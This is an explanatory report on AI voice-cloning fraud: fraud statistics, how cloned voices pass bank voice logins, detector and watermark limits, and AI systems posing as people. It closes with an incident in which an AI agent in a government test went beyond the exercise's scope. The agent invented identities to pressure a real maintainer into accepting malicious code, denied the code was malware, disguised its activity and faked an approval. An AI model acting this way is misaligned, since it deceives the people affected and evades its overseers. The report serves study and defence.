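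- In Cook County, Illinois, a supposed Sergeant David Wayne left voicemails for Erin Keating, whose name he got wrong in two different ways. He later told her to take $75,000 to a "sister court" in Massachusetts, which made her realise that it was a fraud. A spokesman who heard the audio told Fox 32 Chicago's *Scam alert* that it sounded either AI-generated or like someone disguising their voice. Even if a machine did produce it, the voice may have been a generic one that copied nobody.
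- In Georgia and Pennsylvania, recent reports of similar frauds do not explicitly mention cloning. Cole writes that the callers sometimes sounded like local officers.

### Relatives

Calls from supposed relatives tend to leave the least evidence. TechRadar quotes a user of the social network X who reported a call from someone who sounded like his wife, asking for a credit card number to pay for petrol. His wife was at home with him and drives an electric car. He said the rhythm of the speech was odd but the voice "100% sounded just like her". He thought the caller was using a voice filter, because the replies came too quickly for AI. He wished he had recorded the call. His memory is the only evidence that the voice was copied, and some readers doubted that the call had happened at all.

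Another person replied with an experience they considered similar, in which a caller told their aunt and grandmother that the person was in jail and needed bail. The caller claimed to be an attorney, so the fraud didn't require a cloned voice. Stories like this can easily end up in discussions of voice cloning because both kinds of fraud follow the same script.

### What the FBI counted

Many articles about voice cloning cite the FBI's figures for AI-related crime, which were 22,364 complaints and $893,346,472 in losses for 2025. According to the FBI, IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in total that year, with losses of $20.877 billion. AI-related crime therefore accounted for 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses.

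The PYMNTS headline *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* is stronger than the figures justify. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. AI may not have driven the fraud or played any part in it. For example, a victim of a bogus scheme promising profits from AI trading might mention AI without having heard a synthetic voice. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) says on its website that it uses such labels "for tracking purposes only".

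The FBI does not report how many of these complaints involved voices, but its breakdown by type of crime gives some idea of how much of the money could be connected with voice impersonation. "Business email compromise" in the table means fraud in which an impostor, often posing as an executive or supplier, gets a business to send money. Despite the name, it can involve telephone calls.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All complaints | AI-related complaints | All losses | AI-related losses |
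|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8,649 million | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3,047 million | $30.3 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | $929 million | $19.0 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | $798 million | $7.1 million |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI says these scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations with potential victims, and that some also use generated videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives. The FBI does not separate losses from written messages from losses due to fake voices.

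Voice cloning is more likely to matter in business email compromise, government impersonation and "distress" scams, in which the caller poses as a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to distress scams, although it is unclear whether all of those involved AI. If every AI-related loss in these three groups had involved a clone, the total would be about $42 million, just under 5% of the $893 million. This is only a rough guide, because it leaves out celebrity voices in investment fraud and clones that victims failed to recognise, and includes emails and other frauds with no voice in them.

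The breakdown by type of crime also leaves out 8,868 AI-related complaints, with losses of $95 million. It covers only the other 13,496, with losses of about $799 million. Some of the omitted complaints could involve cloned voices.

AI-related losses to investment fraud were $632 million, out of total investment fraud losses of over $8 billion. The FBI argues from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may well be true, but the figures would look the same if most investment fraud had nothing to do with AI.

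### Why these figures cannot give a rate

Calculating how often clones succeed requires knowing how many people received calls with cloned voices and how many paid. IC3 knows only about people who complained. Those who ignore a call have little reason to report it, and deputies in Leon County told WTXL that many victims stay silent out of embarrassment. The sheriff's office in Osceola County therefore cannot conclude that the success rate is zero just because it knows of 40 calls and no payments.

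Local counts are hard to compare for the same reason. Osceola County recorded about 40 incidents in 2026. Leon County recorded 132 reports between January 2025 and some point in 2026. Bell County's sheriff's office told KXXV that it receives about 200 calls a day from people these fraudsters have targeted. The offices are evidently counting different things, or residents report much more readily in some places than in others.

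The label "AI Related" adds another difficulty, because the person complaining may be wrong about the voice. Suppose that *N* people report telephone fraud, and that *C* of them heard a clone. If a share *s* of those people recognise the clone, and a share *f* of everyone else wrongly blames AI, the number of complaints that mention a clone will be:

$$T = sC + f(N - C)$$

If 50 of 1,000 complaints involved a cloned voice, and 20% of those victims (*s*) and 3% of the others (*f*) mentioned a clone, about 39 people would mention one, and roughly three-quarters of them would be mistaken. If the number of clones then rose to 200, the count would rise only to 64. These percentages are invented and the real ones are unknown, so a count of complaints that mention clones could greatly overstate or understate the number of clones. News coverage can also increase the count by making more victims think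 of AI, even if criminals have not changed their methods. The FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so its figures do not yet show a trend.

Surveys by security companies have similar problems. In 2023, McAfee asked about 7,000 adults in seven countries about AI voice scams and reported that a quarter had experienced one or knew someone who had. Respondents had to judge for themselves whether a voice was artificial, and one incident could be counted several times if the victim's friends and relatives also reported it. These problems would prevent the survey from measuring the true rate no matter who paid for it, but McAfee also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against fraud.

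A more recent survey by Malwarebytes, another security company, found that 85% of people thought it hard to tell a scam from the real thing, up from 66% a year earlier. TechRadar cites the survey in its article on cloned voices, but the question was about people's confidence in spotting scams of all kinds, so the increase does not show that voice cloning has become more common.

Academic papers and officials sometimes repeat figures that have little to do with voices. Erukude and colleagues report a tenfold worldwide increase in deepfake incidents and a 1,740% rise in North America, but they also say that almost three-quarters of the cases involved identity fraud, mostly with ID cards. A large percentage increase can also start from a very small number.

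The Cook County spokesman told Fox 32 Chicago that scams like the one Keating encountered were "about a $16 billion-a-year issue" in the United States. He was probably quoting the FBI's 2024 total for all internet crime, $16.6 billion. The FBI attributed only $406 million of that to government impersonation.

### Proving that a voice was a clone

Victims of telephone fraud usually have no recording of the call. A victim who remembers the voice sounding exactly right could have heard a clone, a mimic or a stranger whose story led them to expect a familiar voice. News coverage or a conversation with the police may later suggest cloning, and the victim cannot listen again to check.

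People also have reasons to prefer that explanation. An employee who sent millions to fraudsters may find it less humiliating to have been fooled by advanced technology than by a forged email and a confident stranger. A police force that wants to publicise a warning will attract more attention by mentioning AI. These motives are a reason to ask what the claim is based on, though they do not mean that anyone is lying.

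| Case | Known loss | Evidence that the voice was artificial |
|---|---|---|
| British energy company, 2019 | $243,000 | Victim's memory, passed on by the insurer |
| "UAE bank" case, 2020 | $35 million | Official statement |
| Arup, 2024 | About $25 million | Official statement, confirmed by the company |
| Ferrari, 2024 | None | Executive's memory |
| New Hampshire robocall, 2024 | No money requested | Analysed recordings and an admission |
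| Rubio impersonation, 2025 | None known | Official statement |
| Osceola County, 2026 | None known | Official statement about a surviving voicemail |

The best-documented use of a cloned voice, the New Hampshire calls, did not involve a request for money. The evidence for the three frauds with known losses is weaker because it comes from statements or memory. One reason for the difference is that the New Hampshire calls went to thousands of people, some of whom kept recordings, while a company fraud may involve a single employee on an unrecorded line. A company that has a recording may also prefer to keep it private.

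Even a good recording may not be enough to show that a voice was cloned. Someone has to compare it with genuine speech by the supposed speaker and look for traces of machine generation, which a telephone line can distort. Detection software makes mistakes, and a specialist may conclude only that a recording is probably synthetic. The analysis is even harder if the recording might be edited real speech, as it could have been in Wake County.

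The most convincing evidence may come from the person who made the clone, or from their payments, files and account with a cloning service. Investigators in New Hampshire had access to this kind of evidence because they could trace the calls to people in the United States. The sheriff's office in Osceola County thinks it is unlikely ever to identify the callers. But it still has the voicemail, so a specialist could test whether the voice is synthetic even if nobody finds out who sent it.

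## Can software tell who is speaking, and whether the speech is real?

A specialist can use software to analyse a recording such as the Osceola County voicemail, and a bank can run similar software while a caller is on the line. Clones can defeat speaker verification when it is the only check. The best fake-speech detectors make few mistakes on public test recordings, but new cloning systems and poor telephone lines can make them much less reliable. Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if it screened every call, because so few calls are fake.

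### How a voice login works

A customer enrols by giving the bank a sample of speech. Customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland did this by saying "my voice is my password", according to the payments news site The Paypers. The software turns the sample into a stored "voiceprint", which in many systems is a speaker embedding. When someone rings claiming to be that customer, the software computes a new embedding from the call and compares it with the stored one, often by cosine similarity. It accepts the caller if the score, *s*, reaches a threshold, *τ*.

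A false acceptance lets an impostor in, and a false rejection turns the real customer away. Their rates depend on the threshold:

$$\text{FAR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{impostor attempts with } s \ge \tau}{\text{all impostor attempts}} \qquad \text{FRR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{genuine attempts with } s < \tau}{\text{all genuine attempts}}$$

Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more customers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of customers rejected. If, at one threshold, a system wrongly accepts 50 of 1,000 impostors and wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 customers, its EER is 5%. Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a system's accuracy in one number, but a bank doesn't have to use that threshold. It might accept a lower score from someone who wants to hear a balance than from someone who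 wants to move money.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports an equal error rate of about 5% for a widely used type of verification system when the impostors were other people speaking in their own voices. Most of the error rates were much higher when the impostors used cloned voices.

### Why a clone can pass

The Paypers reports that the Lloyds system analyses over 100 characteristics of a voice, including the size and shape of the vocal cords. The system infers these characteristics from the sound alone, and cloning software is designed to reproduce that sound.

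Cloning and verification also use the same measurements, since developers score their clones by comparing speaker embeddings. A developer who improves that score is in effect making clones better at passing a voice login.

The bank cannot easily fix this by raising the threshold. VALL-E 2's clones averaged 0.643 for similarity, and real recordings averaged 0.779. A threshold of 0.7 would reject the average clone, but it would also reject real customers whose scores fell below it because of a cold or a bad phone line. Banks use other neural networks with different scales, so these numbers only illustrate the problem.

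Adding a fake-speech detector to speaker verification helps if the detector is good. Wang, Delgado and colleagues tested combined systems in a simulated telephone setting, using a score that is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for one that accepts everybody. Speaker verification alone scored 0.687. Adding an older detector barely changed this (0.681), making it about as useful as a detector that guessed at random. The best combined system, whose developers could use outside training data, scored 0.076.

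### Voice logins at banks

In 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox tested Lloyds Bank's voice login on his own account. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reports that he uploaded five minutes of his speech to ElevenLabs and used the resulting clone to get into the account, where he could see his balance and recent transactions. Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI Generated Voice* reports that Lloyds had told customers a voice is like a fingerprint. Customers can't replace either one after somebody copies it.

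A BBC reporter also got past bank checks with an AI version of their own voice. In the BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Santander says that it has seen no fraud from voice ID, and that the method is more secure than asking customers for information only they should know. Halifax makes a similar comparison.

The banks may be right about that. KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login* explains that banks turned to voices partly because criminals already had so much personal data. A thief with a stolen database can answer security questions for thousands of customers, but needs a recording of each one to clone their voices. Santander's statement about fraud is less reassuring, because a bank can count a case only if it works out that a clone was responsible. The reporters' tests show that a clone can pass when it is made from good recordings provided by the account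 holder, but they don't measure how often clones succeed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in July 2025, when he told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints. Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025) quotes him as calling it "crazy" that some financial institutions still accepted them. The criticism is fair for a bank that relies on voice alone, but a voiceprint can still stop an impostor who doesn't have a clone of the customer's voice.

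Banks mostly describe adding other checks rather than abandoning biometrics. Santander calls voice ID "one element" of its security, and Halifax calls it optional. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, Stearns Bank, an American bank, says it combines biometric login with multifactor authentication and warning signs such as a change of device. The same article cites a survey of 73 financial institutions in which 77% considered deepfakes a moderate or high threat, but the question was about applications, not telephone logins. Shearman (2026), in *When Voice Is No Longer Proof*, still describes voice authentication as widely used in finance and public services.

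### How a detector learns

Developers train a fake-speech detector on recordings labelled genuine or fake. For each recording, the network estimates a probability, *p*, that the speech is fake. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy:

$$L = -w_1\,y \log p \;-\; w_0\,(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Here *y* is 1 for a fake and 0 for genuine speech. Without the weights, the penalty for a fake is 0.01 if the network gives it a 99% probability of being fake, and 4.6 if the network gives it a 1% probability. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₀ can compensate for an unequal mix of recordings, such as the ASVspoof 5 training set, which has 163,560 fake recordings and 18,797 genuine ones.

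Most recent detectors add a small classifier to a large speech model that has already learned general patterns from unlabelled recordings. This greatly reduces errors. Working directly from the sound wave, a classifier called AASIST had an equal error rate of 29.1% on ASVspoof 5. Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, attached it to a pre-trained model called WavLM and got 4.06%, although they also changed other parts of the training.

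Developers often add noise, echo and compression to a speech deepfake detector's training recordings so that it will work in varied conditions. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) describes a detector whose developers also converted genuine recordings to spectrograms, then used vocoders to turn them back into sound. The words and speaker stay the same, so the detector has to learn the faint traces that the vocoder leaves.

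### What detectors respond to

Staněk and colleagues traced the decisions of three detectors back to moments in 100 recordings. All three used WavLM and had similar error rates, but they relied on different evidence. The AASIST version responded mostly to silence and background sound, and often treated unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake. CA-MHFA relied on brief oddities in speech sounds, such as a harsh "s", and SLS responded to abrupt word endings and missing frequency bands. Natural breathing was one of the few signs that often led all three to classify a recording as genuine.

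To test these explanations, the researchers replaced each detector's internal representation of silence with one typical of genuine recordings. With its original threshold, AASIST then accepted 99.99% of fakes, up from 4.06%. CA-MHFA accepted 5.50%, up from 5.26%. AASIST's EER rose only to 5.08%, so fakes still tended to score worse than genuine speech, but all of the scores had shifted and the old threshold no longer separated them. Because an EER calculated afterwards uses a new threshold, a company whose threshold was already set would not see this failure in it.

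The detectors also mistook some genuine speech for fake. Most of their confident errors involved heavy compression, including the kind used on telephone lines, and genuine recordings compressed this way consistently received high fake scores. Evening out the loudness of recordings raised the share of genuine speech that the detectors rejected from 4–5% to 8–12%. A bank that used such a detector without adapting it to telephone audio might therefore flag many real customers' voices as fake.

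### ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions in which teams test their detectors on the same recordings. Earlier editions used recordings of about 100 speakers in a soundproofed, echo-free room. For the fifth edition, Wang, Delgado and colleagues used audiobook recordings made on many kinds of equipment. The main test had 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes made with 16 kinds of attack absent from the training data. Contributors tuned their fakes against trial verification systems and detectors, and the organisers compressed many recordings, some with telephone codecs.

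Two detectors that had done well in earlier years had equal error rates (EERs) of 29.1% and 36.0%. Among teams that used only the official training data, the best EER was 8.61%. Teams that could also use outside data and pre-trained speech models did much better, and the best of them reached 2.59%. These results cover only read English speech, not conversation.

The winning system would still have needed adjustment before anyone could use it. The organisers also scored entries at a threshold fixed in advance, assuming that 5% of recordings were fake and that accepting a fake was ten times as costly as rejecting genuine speech. Under those assumptions, the threshold is:

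$$\tau = -\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05}\right) = -\ln 1.9 \approx -0.64$$

A system should accept any recording that scores above −0.64. But several leading systems gave scores between 0 and 1, so they accepted every recording, including the fakes. Developers can correct the scale if they have recordings similar to those the detector will receive, but they may not have any from a new cloning system or an unfamiliar telephone line.

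Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in a second paper titled *ASVspoof 5*, report that many competing systems performed well, but that performance fell on fakes altered to mislead detectors and on recordings compressed by neural codecs. The three detectors that Staněk and colleagues studied made their most confident errors mainly on speech from YourTTS, an older cloning system that copied voices less closely than VALL-E did. A less accurate clone can therefore still be hard for software to recognise as fake.

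### Fakes that people had shared

Researchers made the ASVspoof fakes for a competition. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses suspicious recordings collected from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists. The collection has 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages.

Three open-source detectors did little better than guessing, or worse, as measured by AUC. This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

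| Detector | AUC on its original test | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after further training | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 84% |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 82% |
| P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 86% |

Chandra and colleagues further trained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The detectors improved, which suggests they had been limited more by a lack of suitable examples than by an inability to learn. Even so, accuracy was about 18% lower with background music and about 7% lower for languages other than English.

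The best of eight commercial audio detectors was right 89% of the time. It caught 84% of the fakes, and 89% of the recordings it flagged were fake. These figures may be too high. When the researchers could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it. A fake that those detectors missed could therefore be left out of the test. But people tended to submit recordings they found hard to judge, so the collection is probably more difficult than ordinary audio.

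### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The commercial versions in that test dated from December 2024, and detectors have improved since. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) ran 15 detectors on 14 existing test sets in *Speech DF Arena*. The table gives some of the detectors' EERs. "In-the-Wild" is a set of real and fake recordings of public figures from the internet. The pooled figure uses a single threshold for all 14 sets.

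| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whispeak (commercial) | 0.39% | 9.92% | 1.26% | 3.00% |
| Resemble Detect (commercial) | 1.32% | 16.29% | 3.94% | 12.37% |
| XLSR+SLS (open-source) | 0.23% | 18.76% | 7.45% | 15.68% |
| AASIST (open-source) | 0.82% | 35.53% | 43.00% | 33.16% |

Both open-source detectors in the table did so well on the ASVspoof 2019 test because they were trained on the ASVspoof 2019 training data. AASIST was wrong nearly half the time on recordings of public figures.

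By July 2026, the leading pooled results were far better. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports an EER of 1.45% for its own detector, compared with 1.59% for Modulate's, 2.10% for a newer Resemble model and 2.32% for Hiya's. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper about a rival product, reports that the online leaderboard gives four commercial detectors EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% on ASVspoof 5. The paper warns that nobody has documented which part of the test the leaderboard uses.

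Some of this progress is surely real, but the test sets have been public for years. Developers can study them, train on similar fakes and choose the version of their product that scores best. A fall in EER from around 10% to under 1% on a familiar test may therefore overstate how well the product would handle a new cloning system. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that three popular test sets, including Deepfake-Eval-2024, contain no speech from several of the newest generators. It also notes that researchers have rarely tested detectors on streaming audio, as a telephone call requires.

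Noise and echo remain difficult too. When Dowerah and colleagues added echo to the ASVspoof 5 recordings, the equal error rates of three leading open-source detectors rose by half, an increase that would turn a rate of 16% into 24%.

### Why scores fall outside the training data

A detector learns whatever separates the fake recordings from the genuine ones in its training set. Some of those differences come from particular cloning systems, and others may have nothing to do with cloning. If the genuine recordings all have some background hiss and the fakes don't, the detector can score well by labeling any recording without hiss as fake. It will then miss fakes with a noisy background and flag genuine recordings made in quiet rooms.

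Berisha and colleagues argue that developers can't solve this just by collecting more data. A detector may have to work with many devices, rooms, codecs, languages and cloning systems. With ten of each, there are 100,000 combinations, and a single new cloning system adds another 10,000. The researchers call the growing gap between the conditions that exist and those in the training data "coverage debt". A detector that performs well on average can still have a weak spot, which impostors can find and use repeatedly.

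Berisha and colleagues reanalysed a test of one strong detector on more than 160 sets of fakes. Errors were low for cloning systems from 2019 and 2021 and rose sharply for those from 2024. Errors were highest when the genuine speech came from meetings, interviews and social media, and lowest for read speech. Similarly, in the 2021 ASVspoof competition, the best system's errors fell over 42 days of development, then jumped above their starting level when the final test introduced new attacks and types of compression.

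A network doesn't need an example of every combination, so the problem is probably smaller than the multiplication makes it look. If it has learned to ignore telephone compression in English, some of that may carry over to Spanish. The low pooled EERs of 2026 suggest that detectors can cover a wide range of known conditions. Berisha and colleagues reply that detection depends on small differences between real and synthetic speech, which vary between systems and shrink as cloning improves. If clones eventually have no consistent differences from real speech over a telephone line, more training data won't help. Current results can't show how close cloning is to that point.

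### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 is fake, and that a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged call is fake:

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094$$

If 100 of a million calls are fake, a detector that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of genuine callers will raise 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms will be right, and staff who spend five minutes on each alarm will need about 841 hours to find the 95 fakes.

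A company could instead screen only calls that ask for a large payment. Suppose 10,000 of the million calls do, including 80 of the 100 fakes, because impostors usually want money. Nearly half of the detector's alarms would then be correct, even though the detector is no more accurate than before.

| Calls screened | Fakes among them | Fakes caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
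| All 1,000,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 with large payment requests | 80 | 76 | 99 | 43% |
| 10,000 if 5% were fake, as ASVspoof 5 assumes | 500 | 475 | 95 | 83% |

Screening only the payment requests takes about 15 hours of staff time instead of 841, but 20 fakes then reach the company unscreened. These may come from impostors who want a password before they try to get money.

A lower EER would not make the first approach work. At the 1.45% that *Teffic-Audio* reports, a detector would catch 98.5% of fakes and wrongly flag 1.45% of genuine calls, so only about 1 alarm in 150 would be for a fake. The company would do better with a stricter threshold, which would miss more fakes but flag far fewer customers. It would also have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own telephone calls, since a rate measured on clean recordings could be several times too low.

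How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. Blocking a genuine customer's payment could do real harm, whereas calling the customer back takes a few minutes. Berisha and colleagues recommend using detectors to prompt further checks like this, not as the sole basis for important decisions. The same advice would apply to an AI agent that authenticates callers by voice.

### Watermarks

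Detectors search for traces that cloning software leaves by accident. Developers can also add an audio watermark, a signal that software can find but people can't easily hear.

AudioSeal, a system from Meta's researchers, uses two neural networks trained together. One adds a faint pattern to finished speech, and the other detects it. To keep the pattern inaudible, the researchers relied on auditory masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide quieter ones close to it in time and pitch. According to *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024), the detector gives a separate result for each moment of the recording. It could therefore locate two seconds of cloned speech within an otherwise genuine interview.

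The basic watermark shows only that the pattern is present. An extended version also carries a short message that can identify the model that produced the speech. A 16-bit message, for example, could distinguish 65,536 models or model versions. The message can identify the person who made the clone only if the developer gives each user a different message and keeps a record.

Only someone with the matching detector can read a watermark. AudioSeal's code is public, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes, so a telephone company could run its detector. If another developer kept its detector private, the company would have to ask that developer to check each recording. But publishing a detector also lets an impostor check whether a recording still carries a readable mark.

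AudioSeal's developers report near-perfect detection of its watermark after a wide range of edits, much better than ordinary fake-speech detectors achieved, but this is their own result and may not hold for every kind of processing. Compression saves space by discarding detail that listeners won't miss, which is also where a watermark is placed. Mild compression may leave enough of the pattern to detect, but a neural codec that rebuilds speech from a small number of tokens might not reproduce it. Playing a recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again adds echo and noise and loses some frequencies, so a watermark that survives edits to a file could still fail on a call where someone holds one phone up to another.

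A missing watermark is very weak evidence that speech is real. The cloning software may never have added one, compression may have destroyed it, or the listener may have the wrong detector. Laws can require companies to mark their output, but a criminal can use software that adds no mark. If 1 call in 10,000 were fake and a fifth of the fakes carried a readable mark, finding no mark would lower the chance that a call is fake only to about 1 in 12,500.

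Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence that software generated or processed the speech, but it doesn't prove fraud, because some honest callers use clones of their own voices. Someone could also add a watermark to a genuine recording to make it look fake, since AudioSeal can mark existing audio and anyone can get the code.

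## Have AI systems themselves imitated or posed as people?

AI systems have copied a real person's voice by accident, and have posed as invented people in writing. In 2024, a voice model sometimes answered users in a voice like their own. In 2026, AI agents in a government test invented people and used them to push for approval of malicious code. None of the published accounts discussed here describes an AI system that cloned its own overseer's voice without being asked, although most of what it would need to do so exists separately.

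### Answering in the user's voice

GPT-4o is a speech-to-speech model that OpenAI released in 2024. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's account of the model's risks and safeguards, reports that the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice in rare instances during testing. In a clip that OpenAI published, the model is talking to a tester who is looking for faults. It blurts out "No!" and continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's.

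A single neural network processes all of GPT-4o's audio input and output. Like VALL-E, it works by continuing a sequence, and in a spoken conversation that sequence includes the sound of the user's voice. OpenAI trains the model to reply in its own voice. But if the model treats the user's turn as unfinished, the most likely continuation is more speech in the user's voice. A text chatbot can make the same mistake by writing the user's next message, which looks odd but doesn't involve copying a voice.

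This explanation is an inference, but it fits OpenAI's finding that some of the imitations followed very short, often inaudible messages from the user, who might have been driving and using a hands-free phone or might just have coughed. A cough gives the model little to answer and no clear sign that the user has finished.

The way OpenAI gives GPT-4o its normal voice may also contribute. The instructions that precede each conversation include a sample of an approved voice, and OpenAI trained the model to match that sample. The model therefore learned to copy a voice from audio in its input, which also includes the user's speech.

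There is no sign that GPT-4o was trying to deceive anyone when it copied a user's voice, and that user was the only listener. Apollo Research, which tested the model for OpenAI, found that it was good at answering questions about other people's beliefs but poor at using such reasoning when it had to act. Still, the accident shows that a conversational model may be able to reproduce a voice it has just heard without separate cloning software or an instruction to do so. This would include its overseer's voice if the overseer is the user.

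### Preset voices and a classifier

OpenAI added two safeguards. It trained GPT-4o to use only preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also built a classifier, a separate program that checks speech as the model produces it and cuts off the output if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset. The classifier resembles speaker verification, but it checks the machine's voice instead of the caller's.

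OpenAI reports that in its internal tests the classifier caught every wrong voice, a recall of 1.0. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.96 for English conversations and 0.95 for those in other languages. The tests included clips in which the model had copied a voice from its input, as well as other preset voices and recordings of people.

Precision alone doesn't show how often the classifier interrupts a normal conversation, because that also depends on what share of the test conversations contained a wrong voice. A precision of 0.96 means the classifier cut off about 4% of the normal conversations if half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, but about 0.04% if only 1 in 100 did. OpenAI doesn't give the proportion, but acknowledges that the system disconnects more conversations than necessary when people speak languages other than English.

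The perfect recall covers only what OpenAI calls "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice. Software that works on live sound presumably also has to process a little of the wrong voice before it can react, so a user might still hear a word or two. OpenAI considers the remaining risk minimal, which seems fair for ChatGPT, where the company controls both safeguards. Someone who runs a different speech model on their own computer may not have either safeguard.

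OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two later voice models that can listen and speak continuously, without waiting for the user to finish a turn. Since some of GPT-4o's accidental imitations followed broken-off turns, a model that doesn't rely on turns might avoid them, but it might also be worse at keeping two overlapping voices apart. OpenAI had testers probe the models for several risks, including impersonation, with no safeguards running outside the models. The testers began before the models had any safety training and did two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards.

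OpenAI has also announced updates to other audio models that reduce "hallucinations" during silence or background noise and make the models' own voices more stable. Noise was one of the conditions behind GPT-4o's imitations, so the updates may have made such imitations rarer, but only a count of them would show whether this happened.

### Invented people in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed a deliberate use of a false identity in August 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in simulated computer networks. Agents built on seven models attempted the exercise 122 times. AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, an agent took actions outside the exercise that affected or targeted real people and organisations.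 AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The five other models stayed within bounds in all 44 of their runs. These proportions are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

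That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes but a human maintainer decides which ones to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press for approval. According to Willison (2026), a blog post that quotes AISI's technical report, the agent emailed both maintainers as invented people and used a second account to pose as another human who had reviewed the code.

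A member of the public then warned that the code was malware. The agent denied it and, in its reasoning, planned to delay the second account's support so that it would look independent. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The attempt failed because a human maintainer refused to approve the code.

The agent also falsely told other AI agents, in a fake automated message, that the change already had approval. A company would fear a similar false claim from an agent that handles payments. But this agent attributed the approval to software, and the decision it faked belonged to a stranger's project.

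All of this took place in writing, and AISI describes no cloned voice. The agent invented the identities rather than copying real people. AISI's own staff were running the test, so the maintainer was not the agent's overseer. The incident is therefore evidence that an agent may invent people to get a human's approval, but it is not an example of voice impersonation.

### Why the agent did it

AISI attributes the deception to the agent's attempts to finish the exercise. Nobody had told it to deceive people, but it kept looking for ways to complete a difficult task, and some of the ones it found involved deception. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had everything they needed.

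The instructions left room for misunderstanding in another way. OpenAI (2026) notes in its reply that the instructions identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. But they did not say how the agents could use the open internet, which AISI had provided so that the agents could download tools. AISI says it had not previously been clear that agents needed such instructions. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and discovered the problem when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It then stopped the runs within about an hour.

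AISI does not know whether the agent understood that the maintainer was a real person. The agent seems to have believed, wrongly, that the project was connected to the exercise. If it took the maintainer for a character in a simulation, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real, though the maintainer received the same pressure either way. OpenAI describes a similar confusion in a separate test by the security company Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website because the site's address matched a fictional target's.

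Both developers stressed the unusual conditions. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that Anthropic pointed to the missing safeguards and the lack of specific restrictions on internet use, and said it was carrying out its own investigation. OpenAI said its model did not need to take either of its two actions to complete the exercise, and that it would review how it agrees on the scope, internet access and monitoring of outside tests. The two actions, neither of which involved a fake person, concerned accounts with outside services and an attempt to make a test server reachable from the internet. The server never worked as intended.

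Researchers disagree about how significant the incident is. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents harmful tasks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks similar behaviour in several companies' models suggests the problem is hard to fix, since the companies have strong financial reasons to prevent it and still haven't.

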